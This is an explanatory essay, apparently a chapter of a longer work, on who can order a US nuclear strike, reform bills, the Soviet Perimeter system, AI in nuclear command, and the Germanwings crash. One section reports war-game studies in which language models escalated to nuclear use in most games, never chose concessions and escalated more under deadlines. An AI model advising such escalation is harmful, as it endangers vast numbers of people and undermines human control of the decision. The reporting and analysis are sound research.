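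If the president wants to discuss strike options, the officer running the Pentagon's command centre convenes a *nuclear decision conference*. A military aide who follows the president everywhere carries the options and communications equipment in a briefcase called the "football". President Carter complained that the original war plans were too dense to use in a hurry, so officials reduced them to a short list that one former aide compared to a Denny's breakfast menu. The president can also choose to do nothing or ask for an option that isn't on the list. Planners can prepare a small new strike fairly quickly, with a hurried legal review, but not one involving hundreds of weapons.

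The biscuit proves the president's identity but does not contain the codes that unlock the weapons. The command centre could send the order within about a minute. Land-based missiles could leave their silos as little as two minutes after crews receive it, and submarines could fire after about 15 minutes. Nobody can recall a missile or disarm it in flight.

The order is about 150 characters long. According to Knight-Boyle, it gives the strike plan, the launch time and the codes, but not the reason for the strike. A missile officer underground therefore cannot know whether a genuine order responds to an attack or starts a war. American service members must disobey illegal orders, but Feaver told the Senate in 2017 that they presume an order arriving through the chain of command is legal. An officer who refuses a legal order can face five years' confinement in peacetime and death in wartime.

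This considerably weakens the argument from human refusal. The earlier example of four people acting in sequence depended on each of them being able to recognise a wrong order. The people with enough information to recognise a wrong order from the president are mostly the senior officers at the command centre and the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, while the rest check codes.

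Those senior officers apply the law of armed conflict, which requires that an attack be militarily necessary, distinguish soldiers from civilians and not cause civilian harm out of proportion to its purpose. Lawyers also check the listed options in advance, which should remove the most plainly illegal plans. But this review may make refusal harder later, because an officer who objects to a listed strike has to explain why something the lawyers approved has become illegal.

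### A surprise attack, a calm day and a war

Experts estimate that in a surprise attack the president would have less than ten minutes to decide whether to retaliate before risking the loss of the ability to do so. Ground radars could begin confirming the satellites' warning only about ten minutes after launch, so a president might decide before radar had confirmed the attack. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that confidence in a warning can be very high but is almost never absolute.

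The president does not have to launch. Dumbacher explains in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that current policy lets the president "ride out" an attack and retaliate with the forces that survive, and that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that the United States need not rely on launching under attack. But the time limit and the list of options both push the president toward launching.

Sharon Weiner, of American University, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher in Hamburg, studied this pressure in a virtual-reality experiment. Each participant played the president, learned that Russian missiles were on their way and had minutes to decide what to do. Officials presented a short list of possible nuclear strikes. Most participants chose to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

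That is some evidence that ordinary people given this job, deadline and menu of options will launch. It is weaker evidence about presidents, who have had briefings and know the advisers in the room. The participants also knew that nobody would die, and they may have felt they were supposed to pick one of the options. A real president might find it much harder to kill millions of people, or might be much angrier.

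When no attack is under way, the officers who receive the order have no deadline and can take time to question it. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, said that he would first have asked his staff why the president was waking him to talk about nuclear weapons, and then whether the circumstances were extreme and vital interests were at stake. He called an unprovoked order "the most unlikely of the most unlikely scenarios". When Knight-Boyle asked whether officers might just carry out an illegal order, Kehler said he couldn't imagine it, but conceded that it was theoretically possible.

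Kehler's account is plausible, though he is describing how he hopes his successors would behave. He also said that the officer's job at first is to ask for more information rather than refuse. A president who had prepared answers might come closer to having the order carried out than one who was obviously irrational.

The protection is weakest during a war, when the president has wide authority as commander-in-chief and can more easily argue that a strike is proportionate. Weaver said a strike that would kill 7 million Russian civilians but save 170 million Americans could be legal if the president could show that it would have that effect. The officers receiving the order would have to judge the claim, probably with advice from military lawyers, and courts could consider it only afterwards. Weaver thought there was little protection against "the president being erratic in a war", though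 he was not very worried about a president going mad on an ordinary day.

This has been a concern in 2026, with the United States at war with Iran. *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran* (Kyrylenko, 2026) reports that more than 200 organisations asked Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran. In November, Common Dreams' *Democratic Senators Urge Hegseth to Dump 'Tactical' Nuclear Weapons Strategy* described reports that the Pentagon was revising its guidance to emphasise battlefield weapons and limited strikes. Elbridge Colby, the department's head of policy, said the aim was to give the president "credible, rational nuclear options" in a war against a nuclear-armed enemy. None of this shows that anyone planned to use nuclear weapons in Iran. But a single low-yield weapon aimed at a military site in an existing war would raise fewer legal doubts than an unprovoked attack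 on a city, so officers would have less reason to refuse.

### Schlesinger and Milley

Two senior officials have tried to add a check on a president's power to order a nuclear strike. One was James Schlesinger, President Nixon's defence secretary. In 1974, Nixon was close to resigning over the Watergate scandal, drinking heavily and behaving erratically. Schlesinger told military officials to check with him or the secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, if Nixon gave a nuclear launch order.

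General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, did something similar after President Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol on 6 January 2021. He told officers involved in nuclear command to call him if the president ordered a strike. He also called his Chinese counterpart around the end of Trump's term to say that the United States was not planning to attack.

Neither Schlesinger nor Milley could have legally blocked an order. Knight-Boyle points out that officers in the launch chain would not have been obliged to obey their instructions, and that the two men might have been able to do little even if called. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs advises the president but does not command forces. Milley told Congress later in 2021 that he was in the chain of communication, not the chain of command.

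They might still have made a difference by delaying a strike. An officer who called Milley would have brought another informed person into the conversation. That could have been enough on a calm day, but a surprise attack would have left no time for the call. Neither president ordered a strike, so nobody knows how well either arrangement would have worked.

Informal checks such as Milley's instruction also give generals back part of the decision that Truman took away from them. Senator Edward Markey, who wants Congress to approve any first strike, said in 2017 that Americans should not have to trust the generals to be a check on the president. The scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman argue that relying on military disobedience without clear legal backing is unreliable and sets a bad constitutional precedent.

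The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff cannot veto a nuclear strike, though many people seem to believe he can. In April 2026 a former CIA officer claimed on a podcast that the current chairman, General Dan Caine, had stopped Trump from using the nuclear codes. IBTimes UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?* found no independent confirmation, and the White House called the claim false. Caine could have stopped the president only by persuading him, or by persuading other officers to disobey.

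### Other nuclear-armed states

Some other countries also give one person sole authority to order a nuclear strike. In Britain only the prime minister can authorise one, and in France only the president can. A 2022 North Korean law gives Kim Jong Un all decisions about nuclear weapons. Russian doctrine assigns the decision to the president, but the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff also have nuclear briefcases, and outside specialists disagree about whether one of them must take part.

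Some other countries formally put a committee in charge of nuclear weapons. India's rules give the decision to a political council chaired by the prime minister. In China the Communist Party's Central Military Commission controls the weapons, but Xi Jinping chairs it, and the government has not published rules on whether he could act alone. Israel does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so its rules are even harder to establish.

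Pakistan's National Command Authority is a committee of ministers and military chiefs, chaired by the prime minister. In November 2025, six years after Lewis and Tertrais published their comparison, Pakistan amended its constitution to make the army chief the head of all the armed forces and abolish the separate post of chairman of the joint chiefs. The amendment also created a commander of strategic forces, whom the prime minister appoints from the army on the army chief's recommendation. The committee still exists, so the formal rule requiring agreement has not obviously changed, but its military members now depend more on one man, which makes their votes less independent.

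These comparisons are weak evidence about which rule is safest, because no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and published rules may not describe what would happen in a crisis. The comparisons do show that a state can, at least formally, give the decision to a committee and still expect to deter its enemies.

### Requiring approval from Congress

Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have proposed since 2017 that any first use of nuclear weapons require Congress's approval. Their current bill would bar the government from spending money on a first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike, according to CongressDocket's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*. In an article quoted by Common Dreams' *Dems Urge Biden to Limit Presidential Authority to Launch Nuclear War*, Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists argues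 for such limits on the grounds that the United States has no reason to rely on fast decisions when it would be launching first.

The bill, as quoted by Sirota in *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World*, counts a strike as first use unless the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed to the president that a nuclear strike has already happened. Read literally, this would forbid launching while enemy missiles were still in the air. It would also let these two officials, both chosen by the president, delay retaliation by withholding confirmation.

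Knight-Boyle objects that lawyers have argued for decades about the limits of the president's war powers, and that presidents often use force without asking Congress. A law restricting how the commander-in-chief used the country's forces could also raise serious constitutional problems if the country were already at war.

The Iran war supports her doubts about whether presidents would comply. In September 2026 the House voted for a third time to limit Trump's power to strike Iran. CBS News' *House votes to limit Trump's power to strike Iran for 3rd time* reports that the earlier votes had not stopped the war. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* says that the Senate failed to pass a procedural resolution challenging his war powers, and that the administration denies that Congress can limit its power in some areas of defence.

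But the bill might work even if a president ignored it. Sirota argues that it would help military leaders reject a first-strike order that came without proof of approval from Congress. An officer who doubts such an order now has to make a difficult judgment about necessity and proportion. Under the bill, the officer could ask whether Congress had voted, a much easier question with the same answer for everyone in the command centre.

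### Requiring officials to certify the order

A bill from Representative Scott Peters would instead require the defence secretary to certify to Congress that a first-strike order was valid and legal, with an exception for launch on warning (Office of Rep. Scott Peters, 2025). Betts and Waxman propose that the defence secretary certify that the order is valid and the attorney general certify that it is legal. Their rule would not apply when the country was under attack.

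Knight-Boyle replies that officials might argue about whether an exception applied, which could cause dangerous delay or confusion. She also thinks it is undemocratic to let unelected officials veto an elected president's decision. And an official the president appointed may not be much of a check.

The last two objections conflict, since an official who always agrees with the president isn't overruling anyone. How much certification would help depends on the official. Schlesinger intervened even though Nixon had appointed him. But a president who expected resistance could choose a more obedient defence secretary beforehand, or dismiss one who refused to sign.

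### Giving the president's successors a vote

The Union of Concerned Scientists would require other officials to agree to the order, and has suggested the next two in the line of succession, the vice president and the Speaker of the House. The president cannot fire either of them, and the Speaker often belongs to the other party. The government already has to track the president's successors so that one can take over in an emergency, which should make them easier to reach than most people.

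This proposal largely avoids the problem of appointees, although a vice president usually owes the nomination to the president. Knight-Boyle's constitutional objection still applies, because she thinks giving anyone else a veto over the president's use of the armed forces is unlikely to survive a legal challenge. She also warns that the country might be unable to respond to an attack if the second official were dead, out of reach, or in disagreement with the president.

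That last danger is serious for retaliation, but much less so for first use. If the vice president is out of contact when no attack is under way, a first strike can wait until she is reached. A rule that applied only to first use would still let the president alone order retaliation for a nuclear attack. If Congress also wanted to require extra votes for retaliation, the law could pass a missing official's vote to the next person in line.

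As an illustration, suppose a president orders an unjustified first strike that needs the consent of both the vice president and the Speaker, and each would agree 30% of the time, independently. The order would go through 9% of the time. If both followed the president in the same half of cases and judged independently in the rest, it would go through about 55% of the time. The Speaker's vote would probably add the most protection when the other party controlled the House.

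### Giving the president more time

Other reforms would keep the president's sole authority but allow more time to decide. William Perry, a former defence secretary, and his co-author Tom Collina want to take land-based missiles off alert and end the option of launching on warning. They argue that deterrence does not require an immediate response. Dumbacher describes a milder proposal, "decide under attack", in which the president would decide to retaliate but order the military to wait until a set time to carry it out. She expects the military to resist it because of its effects on deterrence and on allies' confidence.

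Weaver objects to taking the missiles off alert partly because the Minuteman guidance system was built to run continuously and often fails when crews switch it back on after maintenance. He also fears that in a crisis both sides would race to put their missiles back on alert, and that whoever finished first might be tempted to strike. He would rather send more submarines to sea and put bombers on alert during a crisis, so that losing the land-based missiles would matter less. Knight-Boyle notes that an enemy could see those preparations as a threat. Feaver suggests that missile defences could gain time by shooting down incoming warheads, but Russia and China could respond by building more missiles.

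More time protects against a president who is mistaken, because people usually discover that an alarm is false if they wait. It does little to stop a president who wants to use nuclear weapons for a bad reason. Requiring extra votes could restrain such a president, but might not help if everyone voting had seen the same false warning.

Knight-Boyle concludes that sole authority may be the best available system as long as nuclear weapons exist, because nobody has designed an alternative with acceptable drawbacks. Her case is strong for retaliation, where a lost telephone line or a legal dispute could prevent any response, but weaker for first use, where the United States would usually still have the world's most powerful conventional forces and time to reconsider after a mistaken refusal. Requiring a second consent only for first use would change the part of the policy that is harder to defend,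 although the constitutional question would remain.

### The bills in late 2026

Congress has shown little interest. Markey and six other senators backed his bill when he introduced it in January 2025, but it had not moved by June 2026. PolicySoup's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* still listed Lieu's version in committee in July. Peters's bill, which he introduced in May 2025, was also in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025*.

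Support for Lieu's bill in the House has fallen. ProPublica's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2019* lists 62 cosponsors for that year's version, including one Republican. ProPublica's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2023* lists 30 for the 2023 version, all Democrats, and Common Dreams' *How to Get Mad King Trump's Tiny Fingers Off the Nuclear Button* counts 26 for the latest.

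Congress adjourned at the end of September until after the midterm elections. The House had passed the annual defence bill, which might have carried an amendment on nuclear authority, in July, but Senate Democrats were blocking their chamber's version in protest at the Iran war. Democrats then won the elections, but Anderson (2026), in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, sees no direct way for them to end the war. Limits on nuclear authority face a similar obstacle. The pending bills expire with the current Congress in early January 2027. Supporters would have to reintroduce them, and Trump could veto them. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

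## Automated retaliation and AI in nuclear command

A president with sole authority can start a nuclear war that nobody else wants. Soviet planners worried instead that an attack would kill everyone entitled to order retaliation, so they took most of the people out of the chain of command. AI could have a similar effect without removing anyone, if the people in the chain come to rely on it.

### Perimeter

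A *decapitation strike* kills a country's leaders before they can give orders. Moscow was vulnerable because missiles from nearby submarines could reach it quickly. In response, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, nicknamed the Dead Hand, a partly automatic system for launching a counterattack after the leaders were dead. West Hawaii Today (2012) credits Colonel Valery Yarynich with getting the troubled project to work, and dates the system's first combat duty to 1985.

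Commanders had to switch Perimeter on in a crisis, and its sensors then looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. In a 1992 interview quoted in Grunge's *Inside Russia's Doomsday Machine*, General Varfolomei Korobushin said the triggers were a combination of light, radioactivity and overpressure. Other accounts add seismic sensors. *Delegating Destruction*, by the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), describes the next step as an automatic check of the communications link to the leadership. If the link worked, Perimeter shut down, because someone was presumably alive to order a counterattack. If the link was dead, launch authority passed to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker. That person might have been a minister or a 25-year-old junior officer, according to a *Wired* article quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and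 Being Upgraded*.

The people in the bunker could then fire command missiles. Beudot writes in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* that these would climb thirty miles and broadcast launch codes to the surviving intercontinental missiles, whose silos would open even if their crews were dead. Perimeter could therefore work without the leaders who normally gave the launch order or the crews who normally carried it out. Beudot says there were three duty officers in the bunker, while the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising *Wired*, mentions a single man with a launch button. If there were three, it is unclear whether they all had to agree.

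The Moscow Times (2020) cites reports that Perimeter would trigger missile launches automatically, with no mention of a bunker crew. Accounts that include the crew are more convincing, because Nicholas Thompson, who wrote the *Wired* article, interviewed Yarynich at length, and Yarynich had worked on the system.

Perimeter's present condition is harder to establish. In ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, from 2009, Thompson said that the system was still in place but on lower alert, and he claimed in his own article that the Russian government was still improving it. In November 2020, President Putin announced a command post that could survive a nuclear attack. It would serve much the same purpose as Perimeter by keeping someone alive to order retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz say only that Perimeter may still be active in some form.

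### How a dead hand could reduce the pressure to launch

Yarynich and another Soviet source, Zheleznyakov, said that Perimeter's real purpose was to restrain Soviet leaders. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a *Wired* article in which Zheleznyakov says it was meant "to cool down all these hotheads". A leader who knows that retaliation will follow an attack anyway has less reason to launch on warning and can wait to see whether anything explodes.

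Suppose a leader considers launching on a false alarm exactly as bad as failing to answer a real attack. If launching now is the only way to answer, he should do it whenever he thinks an attack is more likely than not. If there is a 90% chance that the counterattack will happen even after he is dead, the expected harm from waiting is only a tenth as large, and he should launch only if he is at least 91% sure the attack is real. The threshold is 1 ÷ (2 − r), where r is the chance that retaliation happens without him. Petrov's 50-50 estimate in 1983 equaled the first threshold and was far below the second.

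Automated retaliation would have been especially useful to a country with poor sensors. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, after the Soviet collapse several early-warning radars were no longer on Russian territory, and most of the warning satellites were at or near the end of their working lives. Russia later began to modernise the network.

No direct evidence shows that Perimeter made any Soviet leader calmer, and Yarynich had a reason to describe it favorably because he had helped build it. Its secrecy is consistent with his account, since a secret system can reassure the leaders who own it but cannot deter an enemy. When Thompson told James Woolsey, a former CIA director, about Perimeter, Woolsey said he hoped to God that the Soviets had been "more sensible than that".

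Perimeter was also harder to set off by mistake than a satellite alarm, because sunlight reflected off clouds does not trigger seismic sensors. But its conditions were not independent, since one nuclear explosion in Moscow, from an accident or a terrorist's bomb, could have triggered the sensors and cut the line to the leadership at the same moment. The duty officers would then have been the only safeguard left, and they would have known little beyond the sensor readings. They might also have refused to launch even if the attack was real, because retaliation could no longer deter it.

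Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs a dead hand of its own because faster and stealthier weapons leave less time to respond. But American submarines would survive a first strike, so an automated system would help only if no successor to the president was left to give the order. That seems a small gain for the risk of a machine that can start a nuclear war.

### Automation as a threat

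Perimeter was designed to retaliate after an attack, but Schwartz and Horowitz warned in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (August 2026) that an aggressor could also use automation to make nuclear threats more effective.

Nuclear threats against a nuclear-armed country are hard to believe, because carrying one out would be close to suicide. Strategists compare the problem to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other must swerve to avoid a crash. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer is trying the same tactic. The chance that a person will refuse to launch protects everyone from a mistaken launch, but it also weakens the threat, so a government that wants to be feared has a reason to remove that person.

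Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea by asking British citizens and members of parliament (MPs) to imagine a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version people decide whether to launch, while in the other AI systems will launch a weapon automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order.

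| | Citizens, September 2023 | Citizens, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Versions each person read | One | One | Both, in random order |
| Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO crossed the line | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | About 39% in both versions |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower with automation | No significant difference | About 9 points lower with automation |
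| Expected chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

The first study stated that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. The other two studies dropped that sentence as too strong, since a real system might include an override. In the first study, 20% of those who read the automated version strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9% of those who read the other version. Even so, between 42% and 47% supported crossing it.

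According to the August article, automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. Only the second effect held for the MPs, who thought nuclear use equally likely in both versions but were less willing to risk it when a computer was in charge. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates in the automated version, or may have thought that backing down from an unprecedented threat would be easier to explain to voters.

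In the published study, Schwartz and Horowitz describe the evidence as somewhat inconsistent. Because politicians have more influence over foreign policy than the public does, the researchers take the MPs' unchanged estimates as a sign that the incentives to automate are "somewhat limited". They also stress that nothing in the results suggests states should adopt such systems. The MPs' nine-point shift was about ten people out of 117, and reading both versions may have shown the MPs what the researchers were comparing. Participants had confirmation that the enemy had switched the system on, whereas a real government would have to work out whether the enemy was lying about it.

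The imagined Russian system would be much more dangerous than Perimeter because it would fire on a warning alone, without a person to question whether the warning was real. Perimeter required a nuclear explosion, a dead communications line and a human decision.

### Language models in simulated crises

Officials may well ask a language model to interpret a crisis or draft a list of responses, though hardly anyone proposes letting one launch nuclear weapons. Two studies from 2026 examined what such models choose when a scenario gives them the decision.

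Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games, against one another and against copies of themselves. Each turn, both sides declared an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what they had declared. The actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions had a 5–15% chance of accidentally becoming more extreme, and only the side that took the action knew that the escalation was an accident.

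At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of games reached threats of a strategic nuclear strike. Opponents de-escalated in response to nuclear moves only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that the accident rule escalated to all-out war.

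GPT-5.2 used battlefield nuclear weapons in 17% of its war games without a deadline and in every game with one. A missile warning always comes with a deadline, so a model that passed a safety test without time pressure might give very different advice when commanders have eight minutes left.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used a simpler test on eight models. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording to make 9,514 questions, and put each question to every model five times. In the 76 crisis scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, to threaten conventional or nuclear force, or to use either. Every model chose to use nuclear force in fewer than 2% of its answers, but chose to threaten it in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

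A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the crisis questions, and on 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models also chose nuclear threats or use more often when advising North Korea (31% of the time) than when advising the United States (10%). Jensen and colleagues note that some of this gap may reflect real differences in strategy rather than bias.

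Payne's 95% is higher than the benchmark's 2% partly because it is a share of games, not of single answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 choices by the two sides together. If each choice independently had a 2% chance of being nuclear use, 47% of games would include it. The rules of the game probably explain much of the remaining difference. Territory moved towards whichever side had escalated further, and a side that lost enough territory lost the game. A person told to win under those rules might also use nuclear weapons, but neither study includes human results for comparison. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US–China wargame, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

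Neither study resembles a real command. The simulated leaders had no officers who could query an order and no crews who could refuse it, and Payne's models faced a power that was hostile by design rather than an ambiguous radar signal. The benchmark's fixed options did not include asking for more information, which is the most useful response to a false alarm. No lives were at stake, and the models lacked the documents, tools and instructions that a defence ministry would supply. Payne also expected newer versions to replace his models soon. The studies are better evidence of what a model might advise than of whether anyone would follow that advice.

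### What governments have promised

In November 2024 the United States and China agreed publicly that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already made this commitment, so only China's was new. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, two analysts interviewed by War on the Rocks (2026), called the agreement a valuable first step and said much work remained.

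The statement commits each side to very little. It is a political declaration rather than a treaty, has no provision for inspections, and does not define control. It covers the decision to use the weapons but not the software that detects an attack, estimates an enemy's intentions or drafts the options. It also doesn't specify how many people must decide, or who they should be. A president acting alone would satisfy it, and arguably so would Perimeter, because a junior officer in a bunker would make the launch decision.

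Progress since then has been modest. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having said in some form that humans will stay in control: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. Schwartz and Horowitz say that Russia has made no such pledge. They may disagree about what counts as a pledge, which shows how loose these commitments are. In November 2026, the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* still urged governments to turn the broad principle into operational safeguards.

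### Who decides when software prepares the decision

A president who approves a nuclear strike based on what a screen shows has legally made the decision, but software may already have selected the signals on the screen, estimated the chance that an attack is under way and drawn up the list of responses. *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, an article from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, argues that human control is therefore an inadequate standard. It is unclear what control means if leaders depend on AI assessments, or if AI has sped up events so much that leaders need it to keep up.

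Scharre and Depp say that the Pentagon has given nuclear operations lower priority in adopting AI than planning, intelligence analysis and office work. That is reassuring about the launch system, but AI could influence a nuclear decision without being part of that system, because the decision would also draw on intelligence analysis. The Pentagon has already used AI for such analysis in Iran.

The list of options given to the person deciding may matter as much as the warning. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* describes experiments in which many people chose not to launch when that option was listed, but most chose some form of retaliation when it wasn't. If software drafts the list, leaving out an option could do more harm than making a bad recommendation, because the person deciding may not notice the omission.

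There is still a good case for using AI in warning systems. Software could compare many sensors at once and find contradictions that tired people miss. In June 1980 the American warning posts took about half an hour to end an alarm that no sensor supported, and a program could have flagged the mismatch in seconds. Leaders could use the time saved to wait for better evidence. The gain is limited because no program can make a radar detect a missile that is still below the horizon, and because there is almost no real data on nuclear attacks from which a system could learn.

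*Automation bias*, the habit of trusting a computer too much to question it, can cancel out the benefit of a more reliable warning system. Suppose an officer receives 100 false alarms and catches 99% of them, so one gets through. A better system sends only ten false alarms, but if the officer has come to trust it and catches only 80%, two get through. The upgrade helps only if the officer still catches more than 90%, and officers who rarely see a false alarm get little practice at recognising one.

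Speed makes this worse if a government uses the time it saves to launch sooner rather than to think longer. Schwartz and Horowitz give the example of the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but a nuclear strike could not be undone. Officers who have to answer a machine's recommendation in seconds can do little more than approve it.

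The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation recommends that decision-makers always be able to check AI conclusions against independent sources. The check also has to bypass the software, because officials who all consult the same model can all be misled by the same error. Asking the model again might produce a different answer, as Jensen and colleagues found, but it would not add evidence. Having one officer read the raw sensor data before seeing the model's assessment would help more.

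### Fail-safe reviews

NTI's main proposal is for every nuclear-armed state to carry out regular, independent *fail-safe reviews* of its nuclear weapons and related systems. The reviewers look for ways an accident, a mistake or an unauthorised person could lead to nuclear use.

The idea of a nuclear fail-safe review is older than the current interest in AI. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe* traces it to a US advisory committee that Senator Sam Nunn initiated and that reported in 1992. In March 2020, Nunn proposed that all nuclear-armed states conduct such reviews, and a law of December 2021 required a new one in the United States. According to NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*, that review ended in 2024 with a briefing to Congress.

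Because a government can review its own weapons without negotiating with anyone, these reviews are much easier to start than arms control, but rivals may learn nothing from them. The European Leadership Network's *Networks Statement on Nuclear Fail Safe* (2026) asked the five nuclear-armed states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty to consider a joint statement of support at the treaty conference beginning that April. NTI has also taken the proposal to Beijing. A joint statement would show that governments accept the idea, but it would not show that they had carried out their reviews well.

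AI makes the reviewers' job harder. NTI points out that earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that testing can validate them and that human judgment is central to the decision. Without those assumptions, reviewers would have to trace every place where AI affects what a leader sees, including intelligence work outside the nuclear forces. They could also run drills in which the software gives a false warning with high confidence, and count how many officers reject it.

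The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* goes further and proposes a binding agreement on human control, regular reports by military officials on their use of AI in nuclear operations, and independent audits. It also suggests automated "firebreaks" in command systems, which would block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. A firebreak stops actions without anyone's consent, so automating it is much safer than automating a launch. Reviews and audits would have to be frequent because developers now replace their AI models every year or sooner, whereas the two American reviews came 32 years apart.

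## The locked cockpit of Germanwings flight 9525

An airliner has two pilots for some of the same reasons that a missile bunker has two officers, but either pilot can fly the aircraft alone in case the other falls ill. One pilot can therefore crash the plane without the other's consent, and the main check on him is a colleague who sees what he is doing and takes over. On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525, an Airbus A320 going from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, waited until the captain left the cockpit and then flew the plane into a mountain in the French Alps. All 150 people aboard died.

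### The flight

*Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the final report by the French air accident investigation agency, BEA, reconstructs the day from the flight recorders and radio traffic. The co-pilot may have rehearsed on the flight to Barcelona that morning. While the captain was out of the cockpit for about four and a half minutes, the co-pilot repeatedly set the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet, the lowest setting. The aircraft was already descending on a controller's instructions, so the changes did not affect its path, and he restored a normal altitude setting before the captain returned. French controllers' screens did not yet show the altitude a pilot had selected.

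On the return flight, the captain asked the co-pilot to handle the radio and left the cockpit shortly after 10:30 local time. Less than half a minute after the door closed, the co-pilot changed the target altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. The engines dropped to idle and the autopilot began a steady descent. The co-pilot later raised the target speed in steps to the maximum.

A controller noticed the descent within three minutes and asked what altitude the crew had clearance for. Nobody answered that call or later calls from others on several frequencies. About four minutes after the captain had left, someone outside used the keypad to ask for entry. The cockpit recorder then picked up four calls on the interphone, six bouts of knocking, a muffled voice asking for the door to be opened and, in the last two minutes, five violent blows. It also picked up the co-pilot's breathing until seven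 seconds before the impact. About six and a half minutes passed between the first request for entry and the impact, which would have been plenty of time for a pilot who could reach the controls to stop the descent.

### The door

The people outside the cockpit could not get in because of a safeguard against hijackers. After the attacks of September 2001, an American team of aircraft designers, airlines, pilots and flight attendants judged the drawbacks of a stronger cockpit door to be small compared with the danger of an intruder. International rules now require large passenger aircraft to have a cockpit door that resists small-arms fire, grenade fragments and forced entry. Either pilot must be able to lock and unlock it from their seat.

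The cockpit door lock was designed to let the crew in if a pilot collapsed. To request entry on this A320, a crew member typed a code that sounded a buzzer for one second, and a pilot moved a switch to unlock the door. If nobody responded, the crew member could type an emergency code, which sounded the buzzer for 15 seconds and then unlocked the door for five seconds. But a pilot who moved the switch to LOCK during those 15 seconds cancelled the request and disabled the keypad for five minutes, and he could keep renewing this indefinitely.

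The override is useful against a hijacker who has forced the emergency code out of a flight attendant. But it also means that the code works only if the pilot inside is unconscious or willing to let people in, so the co-pilot could keep out everyone else on board, including the captain. The recorder picked up one short buzz and no emergency request, perhaps because the co-pilot had already disabled the keypad, although the investigators could not identify the sound of the switch.

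Three years earlier, the same kind of power to keep a pilot out of the cockpit had helped. In March 2012 the captain of a JetBlue flight from New York to Las Vegas became incoherent, told his first officer that "things just don't matter", and left for the toilet. The first officer brought an off-duty captain into the cockpit. When the flight's captain tried to get back in with his door code, the first officer asked the passengers to restrain him, and the aircraft landed safely in Texas.

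The cockpit lock protects whoever is inside, so it helps only when the dangerous person is outside. Someone must have final control over the lock, and no choice of person would have worked for both flights. If a captain outside could have overridden the switch, the passengers on flight 9525 might have lived, but the JetBlue captain could have got back to the controls.

Some changes to the layout would avoid the choice. A German government task force suggested that manufacturers consider putting a toilet inside the protected area of new aircraft, so that pilots would have less reason to leave it. One airline that BEA consulted instead uses a panel to close off the toilet and front galley when a pilot comes out. The panel keeps passengers away from the open cockpit door, but the remaining pilot can still lock the door, and BEA concluded that this design would not have prevented the crash.

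### What a second pilot can stop

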